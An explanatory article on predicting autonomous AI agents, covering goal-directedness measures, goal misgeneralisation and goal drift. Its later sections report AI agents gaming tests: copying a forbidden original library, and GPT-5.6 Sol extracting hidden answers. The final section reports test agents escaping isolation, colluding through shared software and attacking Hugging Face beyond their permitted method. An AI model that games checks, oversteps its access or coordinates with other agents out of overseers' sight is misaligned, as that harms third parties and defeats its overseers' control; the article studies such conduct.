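Programs that use a language model to write software can differ greatly in how much freedom they give the model. Suppose a clinic's booking system sends a reminder one month after each appointment. A patient who comes on 31 January should get a reminder on the last day of February, but the system sends it on 3 March. An automatic test detects the error, and the clinic's developer wants a language model to correct it.

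She could write a program with a fixed sequence of steps, which developers call a workflow. The program runs the test, sends the model the error message and the file that calculates dates, and puts the model's correction into the file. Then it runs the test again. If the test passes, the program submits the correction for her to review, and if not, it reports a failure. The code determines what happens before and after the model writes the correction.

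Alternatively, she could ask a coding agent to correct the reminder dates and give it tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. The model chooses a tool, the surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses again. This continues until the model judges the task finished or reaches a limit she has set. The agent might run the test, search for every use of the date function and find that a billing program depends on the same mistake. It might then correct both programs and write a new test for leap years.

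She can list the workflow's steps before it starts, although she can't predict the exact correction. With the agent, she can't predict the steps either. Some depend on the files' contents, which she may have forgotten or never read, and others on habits the model learned in training. She can still limit its tools. An agent without network access can't send a reminder to a real patient by mistake.

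The workflow is predictable, but it will never check a file that the developer did not think of. If the error is in such a file, the agent might still find it. Falcone and Castelfranchi give this as the reason for open delegation, since the developer would have to know where the error was to write the right sequence of steps.

### How much the operator leaves open

Weak autonomy covers a wide range, because an operator can let a machine choose individual actions, a whole plan, or the subgoals that a plan should achieve.

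| The machine chooses | A van | A program that writes software |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | It follows a set route and decides when to brake | It writes a correction within a fixed workflow |
| The plan | It receives an address and chooses the streets | It receives a failing test and chooses its own steps |
| Subgoals | It receives a day's parcels and decides what to deliver first and when to recharge | It receives a request for a faster website and decides which parts to improve |

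The same vehicle can appear in more than one row. Scharre and Horowitz note that the user of an autonomous car may choose the route as well as the destination. The car then chooses only its actions, though it may need just as much skill to carry them out.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a study of AI agents in supply chains, divides the range similarly. The human always owns the goal. As autonomy increases, the agent takes responsibility for carrying out tasks, then forming them, then breaking the goal into smaller goals, and finally interpreting the goal. In systems with several agents, one often receives the overall goal and gives parts of it to the others. Falcone and Castelfranchi noted that this can produce a plan that nobody knows in full, even though each part is known to at least one agent.

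Interpretation is the hardest of these to fit into the "goal only" row. When a shop's owner asks an agent for a faster website, she may mean that pages should load sooner or that customers should need fewer clicks to pay. If the agent decides which she meant, she can predict its goal only as loosely as she worded her request. The agent still lacks what some writers call motivational autonomy, because it has not adopted a goal of its own.

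An operator can also leave open when a machine should act. Falcone and Castelfranchi give the example of an order to do something "if it is the case", without saying what the condition is. If a farmer tells an irrigation system to water a field when the field needs it, the farmer has chosen the action, but the system has to decide what counts as needing water.

How much a machine is left to decide depends partly on how people use it. Scharre compares homing missiles with the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that flies over a wide area looking for enemy radars and dives into any that meet its criteria. Someone who fires an ordinary anti-radar missile has chosen a particular radar, while someone who launches a Harpy has chosen only a general area and does not know which radars it will attack. The two weapons may detect radars in much the same way, but the Harpy can search for longer and probably over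 a wider field of view, and its operator intends it to find its own targets.

A machine that tries to be helpful may do something other than what the operator asked, even if the operator specified the task precisely. Falcone and Castelfranchi use the term literal help for an agent doing exactly what the client delegated. In overhelp, the agent does more, as when a van delivers a parcel and also collects a return that the customer has left out. In critical help, it achieves the requested result by a different plan. In the extreme case, hyper-critical help, it serves an interest that the client had not considered and does not fully achieve the requested result. For example, a van might learn on the way that the manufacturer has recalled the medicine it is carrying, and take the parcel back to the depot. The firm would probably be grateful, but its prediction that the parcel would be at the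 flat by noon would be wrong, just as it would be if the van had decided whether to deliver.

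## Why a result can be predicted when the actions cannot

A courier firm can be more confident that its self-driving van will reach the flat than about any turn it will take. People can often predict each other in the same way. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, imagines visiting a strange city and getting a lift to the airport from a local friend. He can't predict any of the friend's turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. He finds this remarkable because people usually predict things by picturing the present and working forward step by step, while here he can predict the arrival without knowing the steps or even where in the city they set out from.

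A forecaster is in a similar position when she faces a player who is better than she is. Together with Yudkowsky's essay, Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the following argument about Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997:

1. Anyone who could predict every move that Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue, by making those moves herself.
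2. The forecaster cannot play as well as Deep Blue, so she cannot predict every move.
3. She knows what Deep Blue is steering towards, because its programmers wrote it to look for winning positions.
4. She has good reason to think that it usually gets there, such as its record against strong players.
5. She can therefore be surer that it will win than of the moves by which it will win.

Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being less sure of a capable agent's next action than of the result it will reach. The term is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer whose editor once rejected a story about greater-than-human intelligence on the grounds that nobody could write it.

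Anyone who ran a copy of the program could predict every move, but they could also play as well as Deep Blue by relaying the copy's moves, so the first premise still holds. The second step shows only that she will get some moves wrong. She may still predict others, since even a beginner can predict the next move when a king in check has only one square to go to.

Yudkowsky also asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than some ordinary grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so in any position he would predict the best move he could find for either of them. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore does not change which moves he predicts, but it does lead him to give more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

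### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A forecaster can be sure of a game's result while unsure of the moves, even though the moves determine the result. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary counterpart to the chess computer Deep Blue, called RandomBlue. In each position, the forecaster writes down how likely she thinks Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. She then has the same expectations about either player's next move, but she expects their games to end very differently.

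Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that the forecaster is a beginner who sees 20 legal moves and has no idea which Deep Blue will prefer, so she gives each of them 5 per cent. RandomBlue will then move completely at random. Each machine plays an opponent who also moves at random, and a coin decides any drawn game. She might give Deep Blue a 99 per cent chance of winning, but should give RandomBlue only 50 per cent. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

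$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of the *i*th possibility, and uncertainty is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next move | 4.32 bits | 4.32 bits |
| Chance of winning (invented) | 99% | 50% |
| Uncertainty about the result | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |

The probabilities for the next move leave out how each player chooses it, which the forecaster knows. Suppose the road to the airport forks ten times, only one of the two branches at each fork leads there, and the visitor doesn't know which. She gives each branch a 50 per cent chance of being taken, whether her driver knows the city or tosses a coin at every fork. But the driver who knows the city always reaches the airport, while the one who tosses a coin reaches it on about one trip in 1,024.

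A forecaster who could see every consequence of the rules of chess would know the best moves and wouldn't need to rely on Deep Blue's skill. No human can see every consequence, and a footnote to *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that Stockfish, a much stronger modern program, can't either. But a stronger player knows more of these consequences than a weaker one, so the weaker player can learn something about the game from a move that surprises her.

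A player should interpret a surprising move differently depending on which machine made it. Suppose a club player has just captured a knight. She gives a 70 per cent chance that Deep Blue will recapture, and a 1 per cent chance that it will make a certain move that leaves its queen undefended. If Deep Blue leaves the queen undefended, it must have rated that move above the recapture. She has probably missed something, perhaps a trap, and should expect a worse result than she did before the move. If RandomBlue, which picks moves at random according to her probabilities, makes the same move, it has simply happened to pick an unlikely one. The move is probably as bad as it looks, and she can take the queen.

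Yudkowsky had used a similar player, built from his own guesses about Kasparov's moves, in *Expected Creative Surprises*. One reader objected that such a player would hardly ever blunder, because a sensible forecaster would give blunders almost no chance. But a player with a 1 per cent chance of blundering on each move has about a one-in-three chance of blundering at least once in forty moves. Another reader noted that a stronger forecaster would produce a stronger random player. If the forecaster could predict each of Deep Blue's moves with certainty, RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue.

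Someone playing against an opponent who moves at random cannot predict the moves, but she can confidently predict that she will win. So a predictable result after unpredictable moves is evidence of the opponent's skill only if random moves would seldom lead to that result.

### Unpredictable for different reasons

A control system adjusts its actions as circumstances change to keep its result the same, so the result can be predicted even when the actions can't. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* used his thermostat to explain why he found nothing strange in Yudkowsky's examples. When it is set to 20 °C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but he can't predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

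Someone predicting what a thermostat will do, or how most of the drive to the airport will go, mainly lacks facts about the surroundings. A beginner watching Deep Blue play chess can already see the whole board, so she would have to become a stronger player to predict its moves.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes a broader problem. An agent is cognitively uncontainable for someone who can't hold all its possible strategies in her mind. The classic cause is superior intelligence, but he says a less capable machine could also be uncontainable if it searched among options that humans find hard to think about. He believes most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things describe this second case. A forecaster who fails to predict such a machine's actions has no reason to expect it to succeed.

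Whether an agent is containable also depends on the domain. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, and she can predict that result because she can play perfectly too. A chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board but containable off it, because she knows it won't knock the board over. Yudkowsky warns that every game and every computer is part of a much more complicated world. If a noughts-and-crosses program could turn some of its transistors into a radio transmitter, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, it would have options that no analysis of the game would reveal.

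In the strong form of uncontainability, a forecaster wouldn't recognise a successful plan even if she saw it. Yudkowsky imagines showing a drawing of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person could understand running cold river water over the walls, but wouldn't know the physics behind the air conditioner. An operator in this position can't check a machine's plan by reading it, and has to rely on the machine's track record.

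### Dennett's three stances

Dennett calls the ways people predict things "stances". From the physical stance, a forecaster uses the laws of physics and what she knows about the thing's material and structure. From the design stance, she ignores these details and assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. For example, she can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its setting, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. From the intentional stance, she treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The human in Dennett's example treated the driver this way when competing with a Martian to predict the arrival of Mrs Gardner's dinner guests.

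A forecaster could try all three stances on Deep Blue. To use the physical stance, she would have to follow the current through its circuits, which would take far too long. With the design stance, she can make some useful predictions, such as that it will make only legal moves and keep to its time limit. With the intentional stance, she treats it as wanting to win and predicts that it will make a strong move.

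People normally use the intentional stance to predict actions as well as results. Someone who knows that a friend is thirsty, and that the friend believes there is milk in the fridge, will predict that the friend will go to the fridge. This doesn't work with a chess player much stronger than the forecaster. She can correctly predict that the player will make the best move, but she can't work out which move that is. She can still predict that the player will win.

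Dennett argues that it makes sense to attribute goals to a thing to the extent that doing so helps predict what it does. This suggests testing whether a machine has a goal by comparing how well different kinds of description predict what it does.

### Mechanism or goal?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a calculation. They start with three examples from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat if the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which they use a neural network from the Go program AlphaGo. "It wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description of the network than a list of its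 numerical weights. It is natural to describe the network this way even though it can play well without searching ahead.

Their test treats a "device" as something that maps its inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" as something that chooses outputs to reach a goal. If both are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

*M<sub>g</sub>* is the average probability of the observed behaviour under all the agent descriptions that the observer considers, and *M<sub>d</sub>* is the same average for device descriptions. Both averages weight each description by how plausible it was beforehand.

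Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move. An agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons, and it usually took the best step towards it. The table gives the negative logarithm of the behaviour's probability under each explanation, so the lower number marks the better one.

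| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight path to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as probable if the triangle is an agent than if it is a device. The clumsy journey to the blue balloon is also classified as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device would have been unlikely to get there. Neither the agent description nor the device description predicts the random moves well.

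In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When the calculation assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the device description explained this path better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent description explained it much better. The classification therefore depends on which descriptions the observer has considered. An observer who hasn't considered a machine's real goal may wrongly classify the machine as a device.

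### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a particular goal helps to predict behaviour. They call their answer maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi'(a_t \mid o_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A_t|}\right)\right]$$

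The utility function *U* scores outcomes by how well they satisfy the supposed goal. The policy *π* is the machine's actual behaviour. At each step *t*, the machine observes *o<sub>t</sub>* and takes action *a<sub>t</sub>* from the available set *A<sub>t</sub>*. The set *Π<sub>U</sub>* contains one or more model policies for every possible level of success, from the worst to the best. Each model is as random as it can be while still reaching its level. The formula takes the score of the model that best predicts the machine's actions and subtracts the score of a forecast that treats all actions as equally likely.

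Their small example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right. The mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

Someone who guesses at random scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. This value is 0.69, the highest possible here, for a mouse that always goes to the cheese, and zero for one that ignores it. It is also 0.69 for a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, since the goal is just as useful for predicting its moves.

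MacDermott and colleagues also tested MEG in a grid with a cliff along one edge. They enlarged the target from one square to as many as four squares along each of two edges, and measured policies that were optimal for each target. Goal-directedness towards the whole target fell as the target grew. More policies succeed when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that a machine was aiming at it.

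The measure has limits. Its score depends on which outcomes the observer chooses to measure. Any machine that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for goal-directedness when measured against its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it produces would not be informative. A machine may also seem to have no goal because nobody measured the right one. A goal that predicts behaviour well in one setting may not do so in another.

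### Language models with a stated goal

Testing a language model is simpler in one way, because the experimenter gives it a goal in the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether models use all the ability they have in pursuit of such a goal. They defined goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full ability} - \text{random performance}}$$

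In one task, a model had to stack the two tallest of several blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement contained a random error. To estimate how well each model could do at full ability, the researchers first asked it only to find a block's height, then calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully in the larger task. In an invented example, random towers average 15 cm, careful ones would average 18 cm, and the model's own average 17 cm. The model gains 2 cm of a possible 3 cm over random, so its score is two-thirds.

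Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and most built worse towers as a result. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block but took only one. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but did not make it fully goal-directed. The two best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to a full score.

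Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025 on models that companies have since replaced, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the distinction still matters for prediction, because an operator who has seen a model do every part of a job well may expect it to do the whole job well, and these models often did not. The researchers suggest that training may have given the models competing goals, such as keeping answers short.

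Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined tests of behaviour with measurements inside the model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to move one step at a time to a goal square on a grid it could see in full. It chose the best available step 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

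Then the researchers removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken steps were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. The operator stated the goal correctly and the model nearly always reached it, but she would not have predicted the detours.

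The researchers also trained a small program, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The picture was blurred. On average, about 58 per cent of the model's wrong steps would have been right if the grid had matched the reconstruction. These mistakes may therefore come more from a poor picture of the grid than from weak pursuit of the goal.

A second probe, used to read the model's plan from its internal activity just before the first move, predicted that move correctly 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. A similar probe, using activity from before the model began to reason, predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, against about 0.1 per cent for guessing. Access to a machine's internals can therefore improve a forecast of its means, but in this experiment the benefit shrank quickly after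 the first step. Altering the activity that the probes read did not reliably change what the model did, so it remains unclear how much that activity causes the model's choices.

Arghal and colleagues looked inside the model partly in response to critics of purely behavioural tests. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), by Rajcic and Søgaard, argues that such tests have problems when goals are vague or coarse, when there is uncertainty, or when several agents interact. These conditions are common outside the laboratory, but a grid with one marked goal square avoids nearly all of them.

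### When the result is unpredictable too

The argument about Deep Blue works only if the forecaster correctly judges how competent the player is at the task at hand. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, gives the score of Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov as 3.5 to 2.5. Someone who knew Deep Blue's goal could have predicted confidently that it would beat an amateur, but not that it would beat Kasparov. Yudkowsky similarly has to assume that his friend plans well and knows the city.

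The forecaster must also know the goal. If the friend secretly wants his guest to stay another night, his knowledge of the city makes it more likely that they will miss the flight. A parent who lets a child win at chess is another example, because the parent's skill makes the wrong forecast more certain to fail. (A forecaster who doesn't know the goal may still guess some of the means, since many goals require similar resources, an idea called instrumental convergence.)

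Finally, skill has to make a difference to the result. Nobody can calculate a pinball's path around the bumpers, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* asked whether this made gravity a genius. It doesn't, because almost every path leads to the hole and no skill is required. MacDermott and colleagues' test with larger targets supports this answer, since reaching an easy target is poor evidence of aiming at it. Another reader suggested that pinball differs from Kasparov's chess because the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will finish, while the odds of each of his moves are not enough to predict that he will win.

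Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, uses the same game for a different objection, which is that chaos limits what any intelligence can do. He considers a ball bouncing between three round discs on a flat, frictionless table, where the player wants to keep it among the discs for as long as possible. If the ball hits a disc slightly to one side of the expected point, it meets the curved surface at a slightly different angle and leaves in a different direction. The error then grows as the ball crosses to the next disc. After *n* bounces it is at least

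$$d_n = \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^n d_0$$

where *d*<sub>0</sub> is the initial error, *R* is the radius of a disc and *L* is the gap between discs. With a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm, the error grows fivefold at each bounce. An initial error the width of an atom, about 10<sup>−10</sup> m, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is enough to miss a disc entirely. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball much more precisely, so no amount of intelligence would help.

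Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score well and return it to the flippers, which keeps it away from the areas where its motion is chaotic. Readers on the forum LessWrong saw this as a weakness in his argument. One commented under the forum's copy of his essay that control usually means avoiding chaotic situations. Another, replying to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argued that intelligence is about acting to steer events towards intended outcomes rather than predicting things in isolation.

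Both sides seem right about different results. A forecaster can be confident that a professional will outscore a beginner, because the professional can choose shots that avoid the chaos. She can't be confident that either player will keep the ball among the three discs for twenty bounces, because nobody can do that on purpose. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's essay, adds that forecasters can often still predict statistics of a chaotic motion. A courier firm relies on both kinds of forecast. Its van keeps its distance from erratic drivers, and its promise of delivery by noon leaves time for an ordinary number of delays.

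### What a correct forecast leaves open

A forecast can be right about the result and still miss something important that happens along the way. The friend might run red lights on the way to the airport. He would arrive on time, as his passenger predicted, but she might not have accepted the lift if she had known.

The van's route planner shows how this happens in a machine. In the earlier example, the van went through the market because that took 11 minutes and the direct road to the bridge took 12. On Saturdays, suppose the market street is full of stalls and shoppers. If the planner compares routes only by time, and the market is still slightly faster, the van will go that way. Shoppers will have to move out of its way, and the parcel will arrive when the firm said it would.

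This matters less in chess, where people don't mind how many pieces the winner lost. Elsewhere, people care about the means as well as the end. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles depend on an agent pursuing its goal only partially. In their example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. A goal-directedness score doesn't show whether a machine stays within such limits unless the tester has included them in the goal.

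A better planner can make the problem worse. It is more likely to deliver on time, so the firm can be surer of the result. But it may also find routes that nobody at the firm has considered, and the firm will know less about what those routes involve. The firm can penalize driving through crowds, or forbid the market street on Saturdays, but only after someone there has realized that a route might go through shoppers.

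## When the goal pursued is not the goal specified

To predict what a capable machine will bring about, a forecaster has to know which goal it pursues. The pursued goal is the objective that best explains what the machine does. It may differ from the specified goal, which is the objective as the operator or developer expressed it in words, code or a reward signal, so even the operator who set the goal may not know which one the machine pursues. Putting a self-driving van in the "goal only" row of the table of four combinations assumes that the firm can work out the pursued goal from the specified one.

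This assumption can fail because the specification left something out, or because the machine learned the wrong goal from a correct specification. A machine can also start to pursue a step towards the goal as if it were the goal itself, or lose track of its goal during a long job.

### An incomplete specification

Suppose a courier firm sets its dispatching software to minimise late deliveries, and counts a parcel as late if it arrives after noon. On an ordinary morning, 92 parcels out of 100 arrive on time and eight are late. The software finds that leaving those eight parcels in the depot reduces late deliveries to zero, because only parcels that arrive can count as late.

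This is specification gaming, which means meeting a goal as written in a way its author did not intend. The software does exactly what the firm wrote, but the firm forecasts badly because it bases its forecast on what it meant, which included delivering all the parcels. A program that searches for the best score ignores anything the score leaves out, and people leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. A more capable program is also more likely to find the loophole.

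Training can reinforce such a discovery. An OpenAI technical report of August 2026 describes an agent asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent was given access only to the library's inputs and outputs, but it found a way to reach the original program and copied it into its answer. Training rewarded this, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that various kinds of cheating became more common over the training runs behind one of its research models. It adds that cheating is hard to distinguish from acceptable behaviour, because developers often want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts.

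Cheating also makes a model's capability hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

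When METR scored cheating as failure, as it normally does, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours but widened the interval to between 13 and 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gave over 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and believes that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats.

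An operator who wants to know how long a task the model can finish within the rules can use the lowest figure, 11.3 hours. The highest, over 270 hours, measures how well the model can get a test to register a pass. The tasks in effect specified two goals, one in the instructions and one in the scoring, and someone who read only the instructions would often have been wrong about which one the model would pursue.

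### The wrong goal from the right reward

A machine can also learn the wrong goal when the specification is complete. In goal misgeneralisation, the learned goal matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new situations.

The standard example comes from *CoinRun*, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so an agent trying to reach the coin would have earned the same rewards as one trying to reach the right-hand end. When researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still reached the end of the level but often missed the coin.

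The reward was correct, so an operator who read the code would have predicted that the agent would go for the coin. Watching it reach the coin in the training levels would have made her more confident. She could have discovered her mistake only by watching it play a level where the coin was not at the right-hand end.

Varying the training levels helps an agent learn the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. When the researchers scattered the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that generalised to the intended goal even though the coin had always been on the right in the levels where the agent received rewards. This agent kept learning in the new levels, without being told whether it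 had succeeded.

These were small agents in a simple game and are now mainly of historical interest, but the same thing can happen in a much larger system. The language model that kept collecting a useless key on its way across a grid may be an example. Developers can vary a feature of the training examples only if they have noticed that it is always the same, and a large dataset has a great many such features.

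### A subgoal that takes over

Most plans have intermediate goals. A van has to charge its battery to deliver parcels, and a researcher has to read earlier work to do something new. A machine that keeps pursuing an intermediate goal after it has stopped being useful has in practice changed its goal, though nobody gave it a new one. Researchers call it "intrinsification" when an AI system permanently adopts an intermediate goal, such as making money.

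Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for early signs of this in language models. They had each model manage a simulated investment fund, with the goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model first had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size, then notice that it had, return to minimising emissions and sell its high-emission shares. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase and measured what each model did in the ten trading quarters after it.

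All the models drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, still bought the right shares after 64 quarters and at worst was slightly slow to sell its old ones. The models generally failed more often by keeping shares they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones. When the researchers combined the switch with messages arguing for profit and then asked each model its goal, GPT-4o mini's answer was usually close to profit.

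GPT-4o mini may have drifted because it was continuing a pattern, not because it had come to value profit. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token (a word or part of a word), most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the text was probably not the cause. They then replaced the models' own past replies with meaningless sentences. The more of these a model had seen, the worse it did afterwards, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to do worst here too. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

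An operator would see the same shares in the fund either way, but the two explanations lead to different forecasts. A model that valued profit might look for new ways to make it, while one that was continuing a pattern would probably keep doing what it had done before.

### Drift over a long task

Goal drift can also happen without a change of phase. In another of Arike and colleagues' tests, the fund's goal stayed the same for 30 quarters while the model received news articles and emails that favoured a competing goal but never told it to change its own. For instance, a model that had to minimise emissions might read an email arguing that making more money would help pensioners.

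The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by how far the share of the budget that a model invested in line with its goal fell under pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent would score 0.2. Models that had to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the prompt simply stated the goal, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o at the upper end. Models that had to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt, which called the goal the model's "one and only goal", removed most of the drift.

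Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, using a score that shows the state of the fund at each step *t*:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{wrong}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

*B*<sub>right</sub> is the money in shares that fit the goal, *B*<sub>wrong</sub> is the money in shares that don't, and *B*<sub>total</sub> is the whole budget. If the model has invested the whole budget, the score is the proportion of it in the wrong shares.

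Every model except GPT-4o mini, which the researchers included for comparison, scored almost zero for goal drift across all 30 steps. From those results, an operator in 2026 could have predicted the goal fairly safely. But Menon and colleagues also had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already mismanaged for 30 steps. Each new model could read the whole history and was still instructed to maximise profits. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift and made it worse. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason at length before acting, usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

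The researchers also repeated the change of goal, but had GPT-4o mini handle the first phase and ten more steps. After the longer version of this history, only GPT-5.1 reliably brought its score back to zero. Most of the others recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old shares.

This matters to an operator who lets a cheap model start a job and a better one finish it. If she tests the better model only from a clean start, she will learn little about what it will do with the cheaper model's history. Knowing that the model follows its instructions over a user's wouldn't help her much either. Qwen3-235B followed its instructions more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash when they conflicted directly with a user's, but it was more prone to drift in several of the other tests.

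A model's own values can affect where it drifts. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes tests of coding agents that had to add features to a program while obeying a written constraint. The agents' likelihood of violating the constraint seemed to depend on how well it fitted the model's values, how much pressure there was to break it and how much had already happened in the session. Drift is not always for the worse. Menon and colleagues also put models in charge of an emergency room's queue and told them to prioritize insured patients, while messages and deaths in the queue put pressure on them to treat the sickest first. A model that drifts in this test is harder for the hospital to predict, but many people would think it was doing the right thing.

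There is no agreed way to test for any of this before a system goes into use. The review *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that current testing has no accepted criterion for goal drift. It cites work in which agents that succeeded at most tasks adapted slowly or recovered badly when their objective changed halfway through.

### The attack on Hugging Face

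In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. Each task named a flaw in a target program, and the agent had to exploit it to obtain a secret string, called a flag, as proof of success. Under the instructions, the agent could use only the named flaw, and any other method would count as failure.

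Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 that no model had ever solved, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. OpenAI had not meant to test how agents would react to impossible tasks. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

The fullest outside account is Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood's chief scientist wrote with two METR staff members. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but the agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared piece of internal software. About 1,200 agents, most of them with impossible tasks, eventually used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face,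 which lasted several days. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and about 5 per cent of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

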